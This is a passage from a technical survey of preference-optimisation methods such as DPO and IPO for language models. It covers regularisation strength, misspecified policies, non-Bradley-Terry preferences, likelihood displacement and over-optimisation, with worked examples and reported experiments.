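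### Equal β does not mean equal regularisation

Papers differ in the target they use in IPO's loss. Azar and colleagues use h = 1/(2β), as do *Cal-DPO* (2024) and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Tang and colleagues use 1/β, so their IPO at β = 1 is the same as the original at β = 0.5.

The shape of the loss also affects how β values compare. Near the reference model, DPO with a given β behaves like Tang and colleagues' version of IPO with half that β, or like the original IPO with a quarter of it. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore corresponds to the original IPO at about β = 0.025. This is the same factor of four found earlier for nearly tied preferences.

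The two methods may also need different learning rates. At h = 0 and β = 0.1, the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.05 for DPO and 10 for the squared loss in the first table, though AdamW's rescaling of the gradient removes much of this difference.

Even a correctly converted β doesn't guarantee the same KL divergence. The approximation averages the h² term over the stored responses, but Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL penalty comes from the same term averaged over responses from the current policy. When they trained models to summarise text, the squared term on stored responses and the KL divergence moved together at large β. At small β, the policy moved further from the reference and the squared term became a poor guide to the KL divergence.

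### Summing or averaging over tokens

Log-ratios add up over tokens, so longer responses can have larger log-ratios. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) addresses this dependence on length.

An implementation of IPO can divide each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before taking the difference, which greatly changes the effect of β. If both responses have n tokens, the averaged loss reaches its minimum at h = n/(2β), the same target as the unaveraged loss with β/n in place of β. For two 100-token responses and β = 0.1, averaging raises the target from 5 to 500.

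In the worked example for DPO, the preferred response has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model. A log-probability cannot exceed 0, so its log-ratio can rise by at most 60. If both responses had 100 tokens, the rejected one's log-probability would have to fall by at least 440 to reach the averaged target. β should therefore be much larger with averaging, and results from the two versions are not comparable at the same β.

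When responses differ in length, averaging also changes the ideal policy. Under the sampling conditions in IPO's derivation, the policy with the lowest averaged loss is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(|y| · (w(y)/β + c)),

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with a win rate above −βc become more likely and the rest become less likely, in both cases by a factor that grows exponentially with length. This is no longer the optimum of IPO's original objective, although averaging might still work better in practice.

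*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Its method uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward and has no reference model. Using sums instead of averages lowered a Mistral 7B model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%. But this result may not carry over to IPO, whose reference model already offsets part of the effect of length. In the same study, the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO with sums and 0.59 for DPO, which also has a reference model.

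### DPO and IPO on language models

Tang and colleagues compared all six losses on summarisation with small T5 models. They relabelled the dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its labels as the true measure of quality. They then trained a policy for 20,000 steps at each of several values of β, evaluated it every 2,000 steps, and compared its summaries with those of a strong fixed policy.

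For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences. The squared loss peaked at β ≈ 1, which is 0.5 in the original notation, while most of the others peaked at about 10. For the logistic loss, however, the paper elsewhere gives β ≈ 1 as the best value overall. At large fixed values of β, the squared and truncated squared losses kept the KL divergence lower than the others. IPO's bounded target therefore made it easier to keep the policy near the reference, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation at small β or raise the best attainable quality.

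In a second experiment, they trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries. Nearly every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the methods performed roughly equally in direct comparisons at β = 0.1. *Understanding the performance gap*, by many of the same researchers, uses this similarity to suggest that its findings about IPO should partly extend to other losses.

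Meng and colleagues tested DPO and IPO as baselines for SimPO, using larger models and general chat prompts. They started from two forms of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The "Base" models were given supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, then trained on existing UltraFeedback pairs. The "Instruct" models were the developers' own chat versions. Each generated five answers per prompt, and a separate model selected the best and worst as a pair.

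The table gives win rates in percent, with those for AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard contains 500 mostly technical problems, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against those of an earlier GPT-4.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | IPO | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
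| Llama 3 Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 30.5 |

DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases, by 3.3 to 6.5 points. With 805 questions, the standard error of each difference is roughly two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The Arena-Hard results are less clear, with IPO ahead on one model and almost level on another. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, IPO scored slightly higher on both Instruct models, but Meng and colleagues caution that small differences there may be random.

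Both methods were tuned over the same four learning rates, with three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and four for IPO (0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1). The extra value doesn't necessarily favor IPO, because the two ranges aren't equivalent. If the code summed log-probabilities, as the paper's formula does, DPO's range corresponds to about 0.0025 to 0.025 for IPO, so three of IPO's four settings held the policy closer to the reference than any DPO setting did. If the code averaged them over tokens instead, IPO's constraint was far weaker at the same β.

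Two other choices may have helped DPO. For Llama 3 Base, Meng and colleagues chose the sampling temperature by testing DPO, then used it for every method. The preference pairs also break IPO's assumption that the two responses are independent draws. Each Instruct pair contains the best and worst of five answers, and each Base pair contains the highest-scored of four answers and one of the other three chosen at random.

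According to *Cal-DPO*, another potential advantage of IPO is that it doesn't require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Neither comparison tests this advantage separately, and with plentiful data, DPO also ranks responses by their average win rates.

IPO's theoretical advantage thus gives tighter control over how far the policy moves at a given β, but neither comparison found that this consistently improves answers. Short training runs may be one reason. Meng and colleagues found that one pass through the data generally worked best for every method, which leaves little time for DPO to make any one gap extreme. In Tang and colleagues' longer runs, answer quality eventually fell under both losses, and DPO with a suitable β and stopping point reached about the same peak quality as IPO.

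## When the fitted policy is not the RLHF optimum

DPO's derivation assumes that the network can represent any distribution over responses and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. With a limited network, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies. Preferences that don't fit Bradley-Terry affect both methods, usually in the same way.

### What the match requires

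Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF share an optimum when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues prove that the match holds for other preferences too, provided RLHF uses the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward. The proof of their Proposition 4 has three steps:

1. Take any reward r and its optimal policy π_r. The reward difference between two responses equals β times the log-ratio gap of π_r, so the reward-model loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r.
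2. Any policy π that gives nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference is optimal for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref).
3. Suppose r has the lowest reward-model loss but another policy has a lower DPO loss than π_r. By step 2, that policy is optimal for some reward, and by step 1 this reward has a lower loss than r, which is a contradiction. The same argument works in reverse.

The argument holds for any preference probabilities, including cyclic ones and frequencies from a small dataset, as long as the policy and the reward model are both unrestricted and some finite reward minimises the loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a finite minimum exists if every response beats every other at least once. Data with a single label per pair do not meet this condition, which leads to the runaway gaps that IPO was designed to prevent.

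DPO and RLHF agree even on a small dataset, provided it meets both conditions, but the fitted reward may be far from the true one. Both fits are also undetermined when responses are missing from the data.

RLHF and DPO can differ on small datasets if the reward model can use structure that DPO cannot. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a case in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward estimator designed to find sparse solutions has an error of order (k log d)/n, ignoring smaller factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, k log d is about 92, compared with 10,000 for d. DPO loses the advantage because expressing the reward through the policy distorts the reward's sparse structure. However, ordinary reward-model training may not find sparse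 solutions, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible responses, so the model can represent only a small part of all possible policies. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) treats each reward function as a point in a space with one coordinate for every prompt-response pair. The implicit rewards of the policies that the model can represent form a surface in this space, and the true reward usually lies off that surface.

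Minimising the DPO loss finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward. To measure the distance, we take the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and those implied by the policy for each pair of responses, multiply it by the number of times the dataset compares that pair, and add up the results. If the true reward lies on the surface, the distance can reach zero and these counts don't matter. Otherwise, the fitted policy depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

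Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses. Call them A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and equal probabilities under the reference. The policy has a single parameter θ, which multiplies A's weight by e^θ and B's by e^(−θ), so it can favour A only at B's expense. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data, the solutions are:

| Method and data | Fitted θ |
|---|---|
| DPO, only A compared with B | 0.5/β |
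| DPO, only A compared with C | 2/β |
| DPO, only B compared with C | −1/β |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.43/β |
| RLHF with the true reward, large β | 0.5/β |

When most comparisons are between B and C, DPO makes B more likely because B beats C, and this makes A, the best response, less likely. With only those comparisons and β = 1, A's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward cannot reduce the average reward, because it can always keep the reference policy. Any change from that policy must raise the average reward by at least the KL penalty.

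The failure requires lopsided data. If A is compared equally often with B and with C, θ turns negative only when comparisons of B with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as either. Gopalan and colleagues' general setup draws both responses from the reference policy. In this example, that would make all three pairs equally common and bring DPO close to RLHF. The example is therefore more relevant to datasets written by other models, in which the best response might be rare. If the data compare only B with C, IPO also moves the policy away from A, with θ = −0.23/β.

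Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It uses the fact that, when β is large, some changes to the reward don't affect the best policy the network can represent. In the example, raising the rewards of A and B by the same amount has no effect, because the network can only make one more likely by making the other less likely. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to each stored response's implicit reward, and allows only changes that don't affect that best policy. It can then fit the true reward differences exactly by setting θ = 0.5/β and adding 1.5 to the rewards of both A and B. This works for any mix of comparisons that links A to B, directly or through C.

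The practical version replaces the strict limit on these numbers with a penalty estimated from the dataset. This departs from the theory, which assumes far more possible responses than parameters. A training set has far fewer responses than a language model has parameters, so the strict limit would usually force every added number to zero. The effect of the correction therefore depends on the strength of the penalty.

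AuxDPO nevertheless did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The starting model answered 25.4% of questions correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO scored 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also tested whether three models scored the better of two answers higher. AuxDPO generally led, but IPO beat it in one test of Llama 3.2 1B. These gains don't establish that a limited policy class caused DPO's lower scores, since the added numbers could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

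### When the reward model is limited too

RLHF's advantage in the example depends on an accurate reward model. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when either network may be too limited. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited data drawn from the reference policy, and score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
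|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO reaches it, but RLHF may fall short |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy, but DPO may fall short | Either method may do better |

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is weaker than the policy, because DPO doesn't use a reward model. This could matter when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as with InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. RLHF has the advantage when the reward is simpler than the optimal policy, for example if judging an answer is easier than writing one. In that case, Shi and colleagues prove that collecting fresh comparisons during training does not always let DPO match RLHF's performance.

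RLHF and DPO can still agree when the reward model and the policy are both limited. Suppose the rewards that the reward model can represent are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies. The best-fitting reward is then the implicit reward of one of those policies. That policy is also the best one for that reward, so RLHF and DPO both choose it. In this case, training on fresh comparisons can do better than either method.

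In practice, both networks are probably limited to some extent, so the theory doesn't predict a general winner.

### Testing the "new desiderata"

Limits on training can have the same effect as a limited network. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note that early stopping and weight decay also restrict the policies that training can reach, and they prove that DPO and RLHF can then have different optima. They also added the same penalty to both losses in a problem with three responses. The two policies agreed without the penalty and differed more as its weight grew. This test is less direct than it appears, because the losses have different scales and the same penalty can restrict the two policies by different amounts.

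Hu and colleagues also raise two objections that don't depend on limits. Both involve an ideal policy π* that reproduces the raters' choice probabilities. Under Bradley-Terry, π* is proportional to exp(r) and is the same as the raters' implicit distribution p* in Dumoulin and colleagues' analysis. Hu and colleagues argue that a good method should leave the reference policy unchanged on prompts where it already equals π* and improve it elsewhere. It should also move from the reference policy to π* as β decreases. They prove that DPO, IPO and a broad family of related losses fail both requirements.

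RLHF's optimum can also move the policy away from π*, because it is proportional to π_ref · (π*)^(1/β). Suppose the reference already equals π*, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C. At β = 1, RLHF squares and normalises these, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At β = 0.1, A gets more than 0.999, and smaller values of β move the policy further from π*.

These two objections therefore apply to maximising a reward under a KL penalty, so replacing DPO with RLHF would not answer them. Whether they matter depends on the goal. A policy equal to π* would give A 60% of the time and, the other 40% of the time, an answer that most raters like less. That variety may be useful in creative writing, but it would be harmful for a question with one right answer.

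Hu and colleagues propose a loss that meets both requirements. Its first term, DPO's loss at β = 1 with the reference removed, is lowest at π*, and a separate term penalises departures from the reference. *Explicit Preference Optimization*, by an overlapping team, extends the two objections to any ideal policy that gives every response a nonzero probability. RLHF's optimum moves away from these policies too, unless all the rewards are equal.

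### Preferences that no reward can represent

Even an unlimited network cannot fit every set of preferences. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward can reproduce the winner of every pairwise majority vote only if those votes contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the reward differences to match the size of each majority.

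Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from this condition. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′. Under Bradley-Terry, f(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′), so the rewards cancel around any triangle of responses:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

*Triangle-curl*, written I below, is the square of this sum, averaged over prompts and over triples of responses drawn independently from the data distribution. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

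Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.9. These preferences give a consistent order of A, B, C. Each has log-odds of log 9 ≈ 2.20, but under Bradley-Terry the first two imply log-odds of 4.39 for A over C, or a probability of 0.988. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 2.20, whereas Bradley-Terry requires them to sum to zero.

Wills and colleagues use I to bound the *excess loss*, which is how far the lowest achievable DPO loss exceeds that of a predictor free to choose a separate probability for every pair:

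(δ²/6) · I ≤ excess loss ≤ (1/8) · E + I/24.

E measures how closely the network can approximate the best reward differences, and it is zero for an unlimited network. The lower bound requires every true and predicted probability to lie between δ and 1 − δ. Both bounds assume finite log-odds, so neither applies to unanimous preferences.

If the three responses are equally common in the data, I is about 1.07, and the upper bound for an unlimited network is 0.045. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that A is preferred to B 84% of the time, B to C 84% of the time, and A to C 96% of the time. Its excess loss is 0.016. For a class of models that includes this fit, the lower bound is only about 0.0002, which is far below the actual excess loss but still above zero, so it rules out a perfect fit.

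A larger model doesn't remove the error, because a policy of any size gives each response a single log-ratio. The differences between log-ratios always sum to zero around a triangle, but the true log-odds in this example do not. Wills and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of neural network, adding width and depth can shrink the approximation term towards zero but leaves the triangle-curl term unchanged. More data reduces only the finite-sample error.

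A policy with positive excess loss can still rank responses correctly. In the example, the fitted policy gets all three majority preferences right and errs only in their strength. Wills and colleagues also prove that the shortfall in ranking accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. Here that bound is 18 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero. They leave methods for estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so the theory doesn't yet show how much this problem matters for real datasets.

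RLHF's reward model has the same problem. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as a projection of the observed preferences onto the nearest set the model can represent. DPO and RLHF then arrive at the same policy, by Proposition 4.

IPO avoids this mismatch because its goal depends on average win rates, which are defined for any preferences. In the example, the average win rates of A, B and C are 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. IPO's policy cannot match every pair exactly either, but under the conditions of its derivation, minimizing its loss still gives the intended policy.

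### Averaging over people who disagree

Disagreement between raters can break Bradley-Terry even when each individual follows it. Gölz and colleagues ask how well the resulting policy serves people on average. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The number s sets how reliably people choose the response they like more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.)

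The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that in some population, the learned policy achieves half the best possible average utility.

Pooling comparisons loses information about how much each person cares. Suppose s = 5 and there are two responses, A and B. Seven in ten people get a utility of 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while the other three in ten get 0 from A and 1 from B. A wins 51% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.14, compared with 0.30 for B. A method that always chooses A delivers less than half the utility of one that always chooses B.

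Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid this loss when each person supplies only one comparison: even with unlimited data, the distortion is at least about s/2, or 2.5 at s = 5. They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. The bounds below apply when s is large.

| | No limit on distance from the reference | Limited KL divergence from the reference |
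|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and a multiple of s² | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |

The analysis allows any policy, so DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. With a KL limit, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, and a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to a mixed population can get those sizes badly wrong. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the distortion of RLHF and DPO may be unbounded, even for a fixed s. Real datasets often lack this independence, which IPO's derivation also needs.

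IPO does not solve the problem of pooled preferences. In the two-response example, it also favours A, the response with the higher average win rate. Given ample independent data, IPO ranks responses in the same order as DPO, so it chooses the same response as RLHF and DPO as β approaches zero. Without a KL limit, it therefore has the same distortion as they do. Gölz and colleagues give no separate bound for IPO with a KL limit. These bounds all describe the worst possible population, so the loss in a typical one could be much smaller.

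## Where probability moves when training on fixed pairs

In DPO, IPO and each round of SPIN, the loss on a stored pair depends on the policy only through h. In the worked example for DPO, the log-ratios were +3 for the preferred response and −2 for the rejected one, so h was 5. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same h and therefore the same loss, even though the policy is now about 1/148 as likely as the reference to write the preferred response, rather than about 20 times as likely.

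More generally, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* shows that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor changes neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1, any probability the pair loses goes to responses outside it.

### What the loss leaves open

The three-response example from the IPO paper, where the reference is uniform but y₃ is missing from the data, shows how much freedom this allows. Suppose raters always prefer y₁ to y₂. The average win rates are then 0.75 and 0.25, and at β = 1 the IPO loss is lowest whenever y₁ is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as y₂. All of these policies meet that condition:

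| y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 |
| 0.415 | 0.252 | 0.333 |
| 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.980 |

IPO's original objective restricts the probability of y₃ much more than the loss on the stored pairs does, which allows anything from 0 to just under 1. The original objective's optimum gives y₃ a probability of 0.23 if y₃ always loses to the other two and 0.44 if it always wins.

Azar and colleagues prove that this freedom disappears when the data-generating policy and the reference can produce the same responses. The comparisons then link all the log-ratios to one another.

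*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for the whole family of losses. A dataset has far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so many policies can reach the same minimum. In its simplest example, one rater prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. With a uniform reference, DPO's loss is lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, even if a third response, y₃, has almost all the probability.

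They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem, a tree with three choices at each step. After fine-tuning on one path through the tree, they applied DPO, IPO and SLiC to a single preference for that path over another. All three methods lowered the probability of both paths and moved a substantial amount to paths not in the data.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The same thing happens in language models. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement*. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the training loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

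Earlier researchers had attributed the problem to limited model capacity, the initial fine-tuning, or the presence of many examples or tokens. In their 2024 paper *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues suggested that it comes from pairs of nearly identical texts, as measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other). Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses.

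The prompts came from the Persona dataset, where each prompt gives a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. Each model had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, followed by DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
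|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | None listed |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | None listed |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | None listed |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

Some of these losses are harmless, since the tokens that gain probability include the same word with a space in front or different capitalisation. But when the two tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability. Models without the initial fine-tuning and models trained with IPO behaved similarly.

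A language model turns the text so far into a vector and scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, including the meaning that made the preferred token appropriate.

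In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, let No be (2, 0), Never (2, 1) and Yes (−2, −1), and let the text's vector start at (1, −1). The initial probabilities are 0.71 for No, 0.26 for Never and 0.04 for Yes. No minus Never is (0, −1), so training moves the text's vector to (1, −2), (1, −3) and so on. After four steps, the log-odds of No over Never have risen from 1 to 5, which is what DPO is meant to achieve. But the probability of No has fallen from 0.71 to 0.27, while that of Yes has risen from 0.04 to 0.73.

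For longer responses, the vectors that the network computes along the way matter too. Let S_w be the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, is

CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖².

A high score predicts a large fall in the preferred response's probability. The derivation assumes training can adjust each vector freely and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, so the score needed to be tested on real models.

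Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all the models tested, the higher the subset's score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. Training on low-scoring subsets made preferred responses more likely. Edit distance did not predict displacement. CHES also depends on response length, because the vectors of different responses nearly always have positive inner products. The high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so length may partly explain why the score predicted displacement.

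#### How training to refuse produced fewer refusals

Displacement is easiest to classify as good or bad when the desired behaviour is simple. Another experiment aimed to train the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

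Gemma and Llama already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. When both answers in a pair are refusals, the loss directly lowers the probability of one relative to the other, but it doesn't prevent both from losing probability to an answer that complies.

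Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. This is strong evidence about pairs with nearly equivalent answers, at least in small models trained on a narrow task, but it doesn't mean that DPO usually has this effect. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests displacement is often benign there.

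### Pushing down a response that was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace displacement to the part of the DPO update that lowers the rejected response. They split the effect of one training step on any other response into three factors:

change in log-probability ≈ −η · A · K · G,

where η is the learning rate. G is the push that the loss applies to the training example. K measures how strongly the network's parameters link that example to the other response, and A converts changes in token scores into changes in log-probability. DPO has two such terms, one that raises the preferred response and one that lowers the rejected one.

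The second term causes what is called the *squeezing effect*. Suppose the next token can be A, B, C or D, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on the token scores to lower D's log-probability. D's score falls by 1 minus its own probability. Each other token's score rises by that token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
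| A | 0.900 | 0.957 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| D (rejected) | 0.010 | 0.002 |

D loses less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains almost six, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression that the rejected label always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked and the rejected label is less likely.

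The full DPO update is milder at the point where two responses first differ. If B is the preferred token there and D the rejected one, the two terms cancel for A and C, so the update only pushes B up and D down. After that point, the preceding text differs between the responses, so the terms no longer fully cancel. The downward push can then spread to other responses through the parameters they share. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this makes the effect more complicated in language models than in their proofs.

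Their account fits their observation that every response they tracked during DPO lost probability, including variants of the preferred and rejected ones. It also suggests a risk in using data written by other models, because both stored responses may be unlikely under the trained model. DPO's weight σ(−βh) offers little protection because it depends on how the policy differs from the reference. At the start of training the two are the same, so a pair with a very improbable rejected response gets the same weight as any other. SPIN's rejected answers come from the model itself and tend to be more likely, but the demonstrations still lost probability in the reruns described earlier.

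Recent work develops this explanation but does not fully settle it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that process images and text, and attributes it to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from good ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that the downward push makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Its remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training away from steep regions of the loss.

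*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO update that raises the probability of preferred responses from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. It finds that the combined update keeps a stable direction even outside the training distribution. The downward part at first worked against that direction and only later helped to shape it. These runs used settings tuned for stability, so they show only that DPO can train stably.

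### A low loss with the wrong response on top

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This is separate from displacement, which concerns the probability of the preferred response. Most of the public chat models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets.

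This happens because DPO starts from the reference model's ranking. Let c be the reference model's log-probability of the rejected response minus its log-probability of the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss has fallen to −log σ(βc). In the worked example, c was 10 and β was 0.1, so the loss had to fall to 0.313, but it was still 0.474. With c = 50 and the same β, it would have to fall to 0.007. The log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by 50.

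The paper tested this with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the main Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the gap widened on pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected the ranking of less than 10% of the pairs that were initially ranked incorrectly.

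For the AlpacaFarm dataset, the formula for DPO's optimum predicts that a perfectly trained policy would reach accuracies of 93% to 99% for typical values of β, but four public models achieved only 40% to 42%. The comparison puts those models at a disadvantage, because they probably trained on other preferences. Length also lowers the scores, since a longer response has a lower total probability. Using the average log-probability per token instead raised accuracy to 53% to 54%.

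Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of quality, and the paper doesn't recommend it as one. Early in DPO training, it rose together with the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's own answers. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, which means the policy wrote worse answers even as it got better at ordering the stored texts.

### Quality against distance from the reference

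That late decline is over-optimisation, a possibility the original DPO experiments raised but couldn't confirm. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for it directly in a 2024 study. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

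For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. Where β allowed the policy to move far, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the curves well:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

and a and b are fitted constants. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. Since DPO's policy is its own reward model, a mistake about an unfamiliar response directly changes how often the model writes it.

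At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from the reference than the larger models, and its quality started to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, partly because the study's version of IPO, with a target of 1/β, regularises more strongly. In the experiments described earlier, Tang and colleagues found a decline under IPO too when β was small.

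One visible symptom is that responses get longer. Preference datasets often favour longer answers, and DPO can extend that pattern well beyond the lengths in the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted its log-ratio. Length was a better predictor in small models and in models held close to the reference, which suggests that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest feature first. A penalty on length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but quality still fell at high divergence, so length is only part of the problem.

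The same study offers a defence of falling probabilities. Suppose the reference has been fine-tuned on the preferred responses until it matches their distribution. The average log-ratio of those responses is then

average of log(π/π_ref) = −KL(π_ref || π),

which is zero at the start and negative for any other policy. Any change at all must make the preferred responses less likely on average. Measured this way too, quality rose before it fell, so some decline accompanied improvement. A falling average is not a sign of failure in itself, and the refusal experiment shows why it matters where the probability goes.

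### Remedies that use only stored data

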